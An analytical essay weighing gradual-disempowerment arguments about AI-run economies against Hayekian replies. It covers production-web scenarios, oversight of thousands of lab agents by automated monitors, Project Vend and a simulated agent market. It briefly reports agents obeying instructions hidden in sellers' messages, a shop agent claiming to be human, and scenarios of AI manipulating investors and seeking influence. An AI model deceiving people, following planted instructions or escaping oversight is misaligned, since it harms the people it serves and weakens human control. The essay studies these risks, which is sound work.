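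People remain buyers until late in Critch's story, and the web sells them excellent goods at very low prices. This makes the companies hard to stop in court, because courts look for harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then have less and less reason to sell to humans, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

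In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Critch tells all three stories to show that it hardly matters whose work is automated first. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where the leader may change and anyone who wanders off catches up while the others keep going. Competition keeps the companies moving towards automation whichever of them is ahead. He concludes that fixing or shutting down a single AI system might not be enough, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

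These are stories rather than forecasts, and some of their steps are more convincing than others. It is easy to believe that a company with slow managers loses business to one with fast software, but harder to believe that strict countries must always give in. Drug companies put up with demanding regulators in rich countries because they want to sell there, and the production web would have the same incentive as long as it sold to humans. Competition also protects some jobs, such as those of musicians and priests, because their customers often want a person.

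### How much of each role people still have

Labour's share is the usual measure of how much of an economy's income goes to the people who work in it. In the United States it averaged about 64% of nonfarm business income between 1947 and 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began. Most of that decline happened before companies had language models, and economists also attribute it to globalisation and the growth of a few very profitable firms. Labour's share is a rough guide to participation, because it can fall if profits rise while everyone keeps their job.

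Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a similar measure for AI research, the share of research spending that goes to capital. They argue that the usual data, mostly tests of what AI systems can do, may not show how much work the systems take over.

Programs have made many of the decisions in financial markets for years. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2016 that high-frequency trading accounted for roughly 55% of US share trading volume. People write the trading programs, limit the programs' losses, and study the results afterwards, but they take no part in most of the individual trades.

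The most detailed figures on who makes decisions inside a single business come from AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Level 0 means no AI is used, and level 5 means AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Anthropic's AI model Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

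So the claim that people were absent was false in every area Anthropic measured, although their role in about a quarter of the work had shrunk to giving an instruction and supervising. That figure also depends on who does the rating. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, a Claude-based agent sorted 15,000 tasks into levels, using weekly samples of 20% of the company's activity. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risk and that other companies have no standard method to follow.

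It is also uncertain how much supervision one person can provide. In August about 30,000 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed records of what the agents had done. Mint reports that each week this system flagged about 100,000 records for further automated review and about 50 cases reached a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, so people saw roughly one record per one to two million through this system. They also saw the agents' work in other ways, such as in code review.

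The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now holds up Anthropic's work, an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, speeding up one part of a job helps less once the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 4.6, and review now accounts for 87% of it. Even instant writing would leave four hours. A manager who wants to go faster has little choice but to shorten the review or hand it to a machine. The same pressure drives Critch's production web, and it falls hardest on the last human in the process.

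For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, according to a passage from METR quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

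People have lost much less of the other two roles. Household consumption still makes up about two thirds of US output, so most production ends with a human customer, directly or after a few steps. If companies increasingly made machines for one another, investment's share of output would grow. A high share for a year or two would be weak evidence of this, since companies also invest heavily when they expect to sell more to people later.

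No major legal system lets an AI own shares in its own right, but owners can delegate their decisions. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business said it would stop paying outside advisers on how to vote its clients' shares in US companies and would instead use its own AI platform to help. The clients still own the shares, but most had already delegated the voting to JPMorgan.

### Shops and markets run by AI agents

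In early 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers. It could search the web and ask for physical help by email, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves when it asked. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

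The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a while, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, added an AI chief executive to supervise it, and required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to more machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss became rare. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the procedures people had written for them.

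People also had to correct the business's decisions. The two AI managers were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions they would buy months later, until somebody pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Claudius offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The Decoder lists manipulation and legal mistakes among the problems that remained after the shop became profitable. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000. Anthropic acknowledged that the shops still needed considerable human help, and much of that help consisted of noticing mistakes.

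Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) took people out of the trading. It simulated a market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors, all represented by AI agents. A customer's agent received a request, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their offers. The researchers had decided in advance what each customer wanted and how much it was worth, so they could measure how well the agents served the customers. With good search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome. But the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some models also sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks.

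A human customer might make the same mistakes, but she would find out at dinner if the restaurant was bad. The simulated customers never ate, so nobody complained and the agents had no reason to change. The experiment can therefore show how agents might fail when nobody corrects them, but not how long real customers would tolerate those failures.

The table compares these experiments with Anthropic's Project Deal, in which people described what they wanted and AI agents bargained for them.

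| | Work | Decisions | Buyers | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Claude, with people to restock the shelves | Claude, with people to correct it | Mostly office staff | The companies running the experiment |
| Project Deal | People handed over the goods | AI agents, following people's instructions | People | People |
| Magentic Marketplace | Nobody, since there were no goods | AI agents | Simulated customers | Simulated businesses |

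In the two experiments with real goods, people kept the roles of buyer and owner and did the physical work. Only the simulation had no human in any of the four roles, but people had to invent its customers first and could stop it at any time.

### How absence can destroy understanding later

People may stop understanding a process over time when it runs without them, although their absence does not imply that nobody understands it, as in the case of Babbage's engine. Because this loss of understanding would be a causal effect and not a logical consequence, it need not happen everywhere, and it can be weak, slow or preventable. To find out whether it is, we need evidence about what happens to people's skills when machines take over.

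In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. That person gets less practice than before, but the situations in which they have to step in are unusual and need more skill.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. When the researchers switched off the automatic systems, the pilots' ability to fly by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, working out what to do next, and recognising instrument failures, which all depend more on understanding than steering does. Pilots who had kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew seemed to retain more, which suggests that people who watch an automated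 process can preserve their understanding if they think about what it is doing.

Doctors may lose skills much faster. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the difference. Spotting growths is also a visual skill, and a doctor who gets worse at it may still be able to explain what the growths are and why they matter.

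AI can also prevent people from learning how something works in the first place. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. But in the assistant group, those who had asked it to explain things did better than those who had just let it write the code.

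The best evidence on the other side comes from the board game Go. Programs have played better than any human since 2016, so nobody needs people to choose good moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 onwards and found that the players' decisions improved after the programs arrived. The professionals studied the programs' moves and tried out new ones. But they still had tournaments to win and spectators who wanted to watch humans play, and someone allocating bags of coffee by hand would have almost no such audience.

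When a company stops needing people for a step, it usually stops training new people to do it. In US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of other workers, although economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The effect on understanding would come later. Suppose twenty people understand a step, one of them retires each year, and training a replacement takes ten years. If the company stops hiring, the last expert leaves after twenty years. To have somebody ready by then, it has to start hiring again by year ten, when half the experts are still working there and nothing seems wrong. If it waits until five are left, the last expert will leave halfway through the first replacement's training, and nobody will be there to teach the remaining five years.

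The US government lost much of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The government spent $69 million on the resulting production problems. Chemists eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern cleaning methods were removing it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity was essential.

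The chemists who recovered the process had trained on other materials, because people had kept working as chemists in the meantime. If nobody had worked as a chemist for twenty years, anyone trying to recover the process would have had to begin with the textbooks.

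## Which claim the disempowerment argument needs

If machines took over the work of a country's chemists and the chemists all retired, the country would lose their understanding of chemistry and would also stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on people no longer being needed. The lost understanding matters mainly because it could make that change harder to reverse.

### The argument in six claims

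Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve people's interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including deliberate acts such as voting (explicit alignment) and the systems' need for human labour and thinking (implicit alignment).
3. A system that relies less on human labour and thinking, and more on AI, will serve people less well.
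4. AI may outcompete people for the important roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this may pull the system further from what people want.
5. When one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to stop too.
6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

A government that lives on income tax illustrates the second and third claims. Voters can remove it, which is explicit alignment. It also has implicit alignment, because it needs voters to be healthy and educated enough to earn the income it taxes, and so would have a reason to run schools and hospitals even without elections. If AI companies came to pay nearly all the tax, elections would still take place, but a general strike would hardly reduce the government's revenue, and a government that wanted to ignore the voters would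 have the money to do so.

Oil states provide a rough test of the third claim, because their governments also depend less on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. The third claim is therefore plausible but not well established, although an economy run by AI might depend on its citizens even less than an oil state does.

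The first five claims don't guarantee the sixth. AI also has to become good enough to replace people in most roles, and people have to fail to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several works, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stalled while companies still needed millions of employees, those employees would keep much of their influence.

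The other gap is why people wouldn't stop the process, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fill it without appealing to incomprehension. In a lay summary added to *Position*, the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they say people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because pressure on one system spreads to the others. People might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion. This can happen even if everyone involved knows exactly what is going on.

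*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. A temporary loss of influence would not be an existential catastrophe. The six claims mostly concern the first condition, but comprehension has more to do with the second.

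### Where comprehension comes in

None of the six claims refers to what people understand. The second refers to "thinking", which is different from comprehension. A clerk who checks invoices does thinking that her company needs, even if she has no idea how the company makes money. If a program starts checking the invoices, the company needs her less, whether or not anyone can explain how the program works.

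Comprehension does come up in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example in a passage on companies' reasons for preferring AI to human workers. Employers have to follow rules about wages, safety and social insurance when they hire people, but few such rules apply to AI. Regulators may find it harder to catch up because AI systems are complex and opaque. Here incomprehension makes the problem harder to fix, and also slightly worse, since every year of delay keeps AI cheaper relative to workers.

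The paper mentions "human-incomprehensible calculations" when describing where the economy might end up. These are best seen as a symptom of disempowerment. If machines decide what to build using calculations that nobody can follow, people have evidently stopped making those decisions, but the same would be true if the machines used simple calculations.

According to a later passage, the complexity of an AI-driven economy may "exceed human comprehension", leaving people unable to make informed economic decisions or regulate effectively. These are two different problems. Incomprehension harms a saver who can't tell what she is buying, even if the purchase turns out well. A regulator's incomprehension again makes problems harder to fix.

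The chapter on the state raises similar worries about law and government. Tom Davidson quotes part of it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025. Politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and "what the law even is". Citizens who can't find out what the law requires are harmed, because they can't plan around it or contest a decision. For politicians, not knowing the law is an obstacle, since it is hard to amend a law without knowing what it does now.

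80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gives a similar example in its profile of the problem. A government hands key services over to AI systems, and its officials later realise that they don't understand those systems well enough to change what the systems do. The profile also lists the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, including keeping AI systems understandable to humans, strengthening democratic processes and taxing AI revenues progressively.

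The ICML version's abstract and lay summary don't mention comprehension either. The abstract changes the January version's human "interests" to human "preferences" and rewords the point that AI may worsen existing misalignments. The first change might matter for the argument about culture, because culture can lead people to prefer things that are bad for them, but it makes no difference to the present question.

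### Changing one thing at a time

Imagine an island whose companies make batteries and sell most of them to the islanders. Nobody understands the whole business, but each step has someone who understands it and how it connects to the next. The companies need the islanders as workers and as customers. The table shows what happens if one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Individual claim | Collective claim | Absence claim | Do the islanders still influence the companies? |
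|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | false | false | Yes, as workers and customers |
| One islander learns every step | false | false | false | Yes, about as much as before |
| A model that nobody can explain takes over the planning | true | true | false | Yes, though they may not know what to ask for |
| Machines do all the work and make all the decisions, and automated companies abroad buy the batteries | true | false | true | Hardly, except through the law or as owners |

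The second row is mostly for completeness, since having or losing one brilliant islander doesn't change how much power the others have over the companies.

In the third row, the companies still need people on the production line and in the shops. If the model's plans require everyone to work at night, the workers can refuse, and the companies will have to change the plans even though no one knows how the model arrived at them.

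In the last row, somebody still understands every step, so the collective claim is false. If every islander learned exactly how the machines had undercut them, the individual claim would be false too, but the islanders would still have nothing the companies needed.

So the absence claim comes closest to what the argument needs, which is that the system can do without people. This can become true years before the last of them leaves. Suppose an employee's planning is worth $300 a day to her company, and a program could do the same work for $20. If the company keeps her, she still takes part in the process, but her leaving would cost the company at most $20 a day, so she can't obtain much by threatening to leave.

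Being needed doesn't always give people influence, either. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, who had very little say in how the plantation was run because the law and the threat of violence kept them from withholding their work. Implicit alignment seems to protect people well only when they can refuse. This point makes the history behind the second claim less reassuring, but doesn't help anyone whose refusal would no longer matter.

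The collective claim becomes more important once something goes wrong. Suppose the fish around the island start dying, and the government suspects the battery companies. If each step has somebody who can explain it, the government can question a dozen engineers and trace the cause. The individual claim doesn't prevent this, because no official has to understand everything herself. If the cause lies in a planning model that nobody can explain, the government may have to experiment. If there are ten suspect processes and each test takes a fishing season, this could take ten years. If a combination of two processes is killing the fish, there are 45 pairs to test.

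The government can still take cruder measures without knowing which process is to blame, such as closing all the factories or ordering the companies to go back to last decade's methods. The Securities and Exchange Commission did something similar but milder when it approved trading pauses before anyone had published an explanation of the Flash Crash. But an island that lives on the companies' taxes may not be able to afford a shutdown, or even the right remedy if the engineers find it. A loss of influence is therefore more likely to be permanent if the collective claim is true, although people can lose their influence permanently even if it is false.

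### When nobody can tell whether things are going well

Incomprehension matters much more in *What failure looks like* (2019), an older account by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano of a gradual loss of influence. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error won't work, because no quick result will show whether the help succeeded. The campaigner has to understand what they are doing and why it should help.

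Christiano expects machine learning to make society much better at reaching measurable goals, and worries that these goals will gradually diverge from what people care about. One of his examples is reported crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. The police start using an AI system trained to reduce the number of reports, which falls from 500 to 400. There might now be 800 burglaries, or there might still be 1,000 because the system found ways to stop another 100 victims from reporting.

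A survey of residents could distinguish the two cases, and Christiano thinks people will correct their measures in this way for a while. But he expects the corrections to become too difficult for human reasoning as society becomes more complex. People would then leave the corrections to machines too, and train them on some other measure. Investors would still own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

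The same test gives nearly the opposite result here. The police officers, voters and investors are still taking part when the trouble starts, so keeping them in their roles would not prevent it. But if experts could always tell real success from apparent success, the first half of the story would lose its main mechanism. The individual claim is too weak to support the argument, because Bob could ask somebody who knew better. Christiano needs the collective claim, and eventually its strong version, that humans could not work out the corrections even together.

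Understanding alone would not solve everything even in this story. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, much the same competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves, and people can remove them only while people can still outthink them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require such systems.

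The strong version of the collective claim is also hard to defend as a claim about every kind of outcome. A homeowner can tell whether her house has been burgled, even if she could not have designed the system meant to prevent it. People may still be able to judge many results that matter to them long after they lose track of how machines produce those results. Christiano's story is most plausible for results that are slow to appear, disputed or easy to fake, such as whether a law has helped the people it was meant for.

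### What happens to the owners

Christiano also made one of the best objections to the idea that absence is enough. In Andrew Critch's story of the production web, automated companies trade with one another until they use up the resources that humans need. In the comments, Christiano asked why any of those companies would aim for maximum production if its AI systems served its shareholders. The shareholders need food and oxygen, so an AI chief executive that served them ought to work as hard to secure these as to secure electricity for its factories. He asked at which decision the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears. He also pointed out that trade among people mostly ends in things people want.

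Critch replied that it disappears because the companies fail to reach a bargain. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. The board members understand their situation quite well, which suggests that Critch's story doesn't need the collective claim at this point, even though the companies' objectives in it are unreadable from the start.

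How much the owners lose depends on how much it costs to look after them. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other gives up some of that growth to serve and consult its human owners.

| Cost of serving the owners | Growth of the second group | Its size after 50 years | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 9% | 74 times the original | 39% |
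| 5 percentage points a year | 5% | 11 times the original | 9% |

The owners become much richer in both cases, but in the second they end up with a small minority of the economy. Christiano thinks the cost of preserving human values is very small, even over extremely long periods. Critch agrees about the long run but thinks the cost is considerable early on, when speed matters most. Neither has measured it. The calculation also assumes that a company with a larger share will leave a smaller one alone, which depends on someone enforcing property rights.

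Davidson makes a broader version of the objection. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stay above that cost, people can tax them at more than 50%. He expects economic power to become highly concentrated, but among humans. In notes that he calls very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

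Applied to the battery island, Davidson's point is that the fourth row leaves out the owners. A few families who own the companies could stop working and still decide what the companies do with the profits. They could share the profits with everyone else, or the government could make them.

Kulveit answered in the comments that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people would depend on it more than they do now. Davidson wondered why, since the state already has to enforce property rights today. Another commenter replied that people who can work have something to fall back on. If a household earns $40,000 in wages and $10,000 from its savings, it loses a fifth of its income when somebody seizes the savings, while a household that gets all $50,000 from investments would lose all of it. This seems right, and it applies even more to a household that lives on government payments,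 because it would have no savings and couldn't threaten to strike.

Kulveit also argued that income can belong to somebody in name only. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs from about the 13th century. The early kings had a lot of say over what these bodies collected and could use the money, while the present king has practically no say. A critic objected that the process was violent, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history of the monarchy is more like a violent AI takeover followed by some sensible surrenders. Both readings still fit the one-at-a-time test, since Charles I lost his power for reasons other than taxation becoming too complicated for him.

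Davidson's strongest point is that the people who run the few leading AI companies and countries would have every reason to ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept the loss. A leader might be content to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over her domain, and once enough leaders make such deals, the others have to compete with them. Another reply was that leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. David Duvenaud, another co-author, argues in an interview recorded in August 2025 that humanity faces a high risk of gradual disempowerment. The interview's introduction summarises the paper as arguing that humans will lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

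The objection shows that "all humans lose their influence" doesn't follow directly from "companies no longer need workers". People who own little could still lose theirs, as Davidson agrees, but for owners to lose theirs too, something else has to happen. The state might stop protecting their property, or every owner who takes the time to supervise might fall behind competitors. Or owners might be unable to tell what their AI systems are doing on their behalf, like the investors in Christiano's story. Only this last possibility requires incomprehension, and it requires the collective claim, because a rich owner who doesn't understand her companies can hire people who do.

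### Setting goals and reaching them

Much of this dispute is about the difference between having an income and having influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, then, because it happens regardless of anyone's goals. By this definition, a pensioner with a generous income from the government controls what she eats for dinner, but perhaps not whether the income continues.

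Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and change them.
- There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening.
- The means of intervening must be powerful and flexible enough to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems that carry out parts of the work must have goals that fit the overall goal sufficiently well.

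Comprehension is mostly part of sensing and deciding. Being needed gives people one way to intervene, because their refusal then has consequences. Islanders whose work nobody needs may see the problem and know what they want done about it, but have no means of doing it. A government may be able to close any factory but unable to tell which one is killing the fish. Control fails in both cases, so this definition gives understanding more weight than the six claims do.

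Control doesn't require much understanding. A driver can reach her destination without knowing how the engine works, as long as she can see the road and the car responds to the steering wheel. Similarly, people could keep control of an economy with many steps nobody can explain, provided they could see whether it was giving them what they wanted and could reliably change it if it wasn't. Collective incomprehension threatens control when it extends to how well the economy serves people and how to change it. If it covers only the inside of a planning model, it may be harmless.

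Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goal. The families who own the battery companies can be in control while their neighbours are not. The neighbours might have lost their say over working hours but kept it over the island's laws. Humans can also lose control without an AI gaining any. Courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine have lost some control over their verdicts, though no AI system has taken it. Chin and colleagues consider their idea of losing control similar to what Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment.

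A loss of control implies that there was some control to lose. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), the user Davidmanheim objected that writers on disempowerment leave it unclear what control people have at present. The islanders never met to decide how many batteries their companies should make, so they may never have set that goal as a group. But each of them could look for a better job or refuse to buy a bad battery, and could expect the companies to respond. They lose that control when the companies no longer need them as workers or customers.

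## What the Hayekian reply answers and where it stops

Hayek would not have wanted the islanders to meet and decide how many batteries to make, because no meeting could have gathered everything that the miners, factory managers and customers each knew. The island got its batteries without one. By the same reasoning, the Hayekian reply is that if people have always lived in an economy they could not understand, they may be able to keep doing so when AI runs more of it.

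### The reply at its strongest

Hayekians who write about AI usually argue with someone other than Kulveit and colleagues, so a reader has to work out how they would reply. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quotes a newspaper article by Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, who argue that an AI planner could not replace the market, because prices come from actual bidding for scarce things. They may well be right, but an economy without a planner could still have no use for people. *Economists vs EAs* uses Hayek in a dispute with effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. It attributes progress to people's capacity to participate in the market order, which gives little reassurance about an economy where they no longer participate.

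The closest published version is Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, bred as a slave, that turned on its creators. Some AI researchers jokingly compare language models to shoggoths. Farrell argues that the market, bureaucracy and even democracy are shoggoths too, since each is too vast for any one mind to grasp. When people understand this properly, he writes, they "stop worrying about the Singularity", the moment when AI is supposed to surpass humans and perhaps replace them. He borrows Cosma Shalizi's idea that the real Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution. Farrell is arguing against people who expect machines to rise up in anger, but the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require that.

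Adapted to gradual disempowerment, the reply might go like this:

1. Every large economy has been beyond the understanding of any one person in it.
2. Many of these economies have served people well all the same, and generally better than those that a central board tried to direct.
3. They did so through prices, habits and rules that let people benefit from knowledge they didn't have.
4. These arrangements work without anybody knowing who, or what, is at the other end of a trade.
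5. So the fact that AI will make the economy harder to understand is no reason to expect it to stop serving people.

The reply also applies to regulation. Duke Magazine's *Thoughts on an ever-changing market system* quotes Hayek's remark that economics should show people "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design". If a government in 1800 had banned every process that no single official could explain, it would have banned the production of the day-labourer's coat, and later of the pencil. A law that applied the same test to every process involving AI might do similar damage, and it would not make anybody's labour more necessary.

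### The argument it defeats

Hayek's tin market refutes the premise that an economy no one person understands will stop serving people. Without that premise, we can't conclude that an economy run by AI will stop serving people just because no one person will understand it. Individual incomprehension also can't explain why South Korea feeds its people so much better than North Korea does, because nobody understands the whole of either economy. This counts against the weaker claim that such incomprehension makes a bad outcome more likely.

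The critic could also say that AI will make each person more ignorant. Perhaps a woman who understands 100 of the million steps behind her breakfast will soon understand only 50. She would lose half of what she knew, but the number of steps for which she depends on other people would rise only from 999,900 to 999,950. The loss matters if somebody needed her to understand those particular steps, for example because nobody else did, but then the critic is no longer relying on the individual claim.

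The basic form of the reply defeats any argument that rests on the individual claim alone. But it goes too far if it treats the whole history of markets as evidence that incomprehension is safe in general. A patient who has taken a risky drug for thirty years, with a blood test every month, has good evidence that the drug is safe with the tests but much less evidence that it is safe without them. In the economies the reply cites, people could refuse to work, stop buying, complain and sometimes vote. Nobody knows how well those economies would have served people who could do none of these things.

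Even so, Farrell does not think the history was comfortable. He describes people losing their jobs to economic changes they couldn't see coming, or caught in bureaucratic procedures that made no sense to them. He notes that Hayek himself admitted markets are incapable of justice. In Farrell's account, people could live with these systems partly because democracy let them organise against things they disliked.

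Farrell also points out a difference between bureaucracies and language models that matters for the collective claim. Somebody can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an official decision and form a plausible view of why the official made it, but he thinks this is much harder with a model. He and Shalizi make a similar concession in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe all large social systems as working through simplified summaries of a complicated world, as a price summarises the scarcity of tin. Language models also use such summaries internally, but some may not correspond to any human concept. So two of the writers who most emphasise the continuity between markets and AI accept that AI may also be incomprehensible in a new way.

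### Rules that nobody understands

Near the end of his 1945 essay, Hayek went further. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by extending the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about ...", and added that people constantly use "rules whose meaning we do not understand". If a civilisation can depend on rules that nobody understands, then perhaps collective incomprehension is no more alarming than individual incomprehension.

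Whitehead's remark gives this idea less support than it seems to. He made it in an introduction to mathematics, where he was praising good notation. A child who multiplies 47 by 36 in columns does not need to think about why the method works, but her teacher can explain it. Whitehead also compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army should save for decisive moments. That comparison makes sense only if somebody can still think when those moments arrive. Hayek's own sentence is also more limited than its most quotable phrase, because he wrote that rules give us the benefit of knowledge "which individually we do not possess", and somebody else may possess it.

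But in the same passage Hayek went further and defended institutions that have evolved without design "and even without our understanding it", giving the price system as his example. People bought bread at market prices for thousands of years before any economist explained what prices do. For most of that time, the collective claim was presumably true of the way a market's steps fit together, and bread still reached the towns. Hayek also mentioned language. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", although linguists still disagree about why. Cooks made cassava, a poisonous root, safe to eat long before chemists could explain how their methods worked. These cases show that a process can serve people well even when the collective claim is true of it.

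This makes the argument from rules stronger than the basic reply, but the argument still has to explain why the rules were good. Hayek argued that people built on practices that had "proved successful in their own sphere". If a village prepared its cassava badly, its own people fell ill, and other villages had a reason not to copy it. Nobody had to understand the recipe, because its users lived with the results. A rule that survives this kind of selection for a long time is probably good for its users, or at least not very bad for them.

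The filter may stop protecting people when they are not the users. Two kinds of automated factory could share a river, each following operating rules that nobody can explain. If one kind poisoned the river and saved a little money by doing so, it might grow 2% a year faster than the other. After 35 years, a poisoning factory would be twice as large as a clean one that started at the same size. But if the factories employed people who drank from the river, the workers' illnesses might cost a poisoning factory more than it saved, so that it grew 3% a year more slowly than a clean one. After 35 years, it would be about a third of the clean one's size. Competition selects among the rules in both cases, but only the factories with human workers have a business reason to keep people healthy.

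The filter also takes time. Poorly prepared cassava may take years to cause goitre, so a village has to keep the same recipe for years before anybody can connect the two. A company that replaces its planning model every three months will have used 80 versions in twenty years, and a harm that appears in the twentieth year could come from any of them, or from several together. If most companies use versions of the same few models, there will also be fewer differences to compare. It would be easier to explain why the island's fish are dying if half the factories had kept their old methods.

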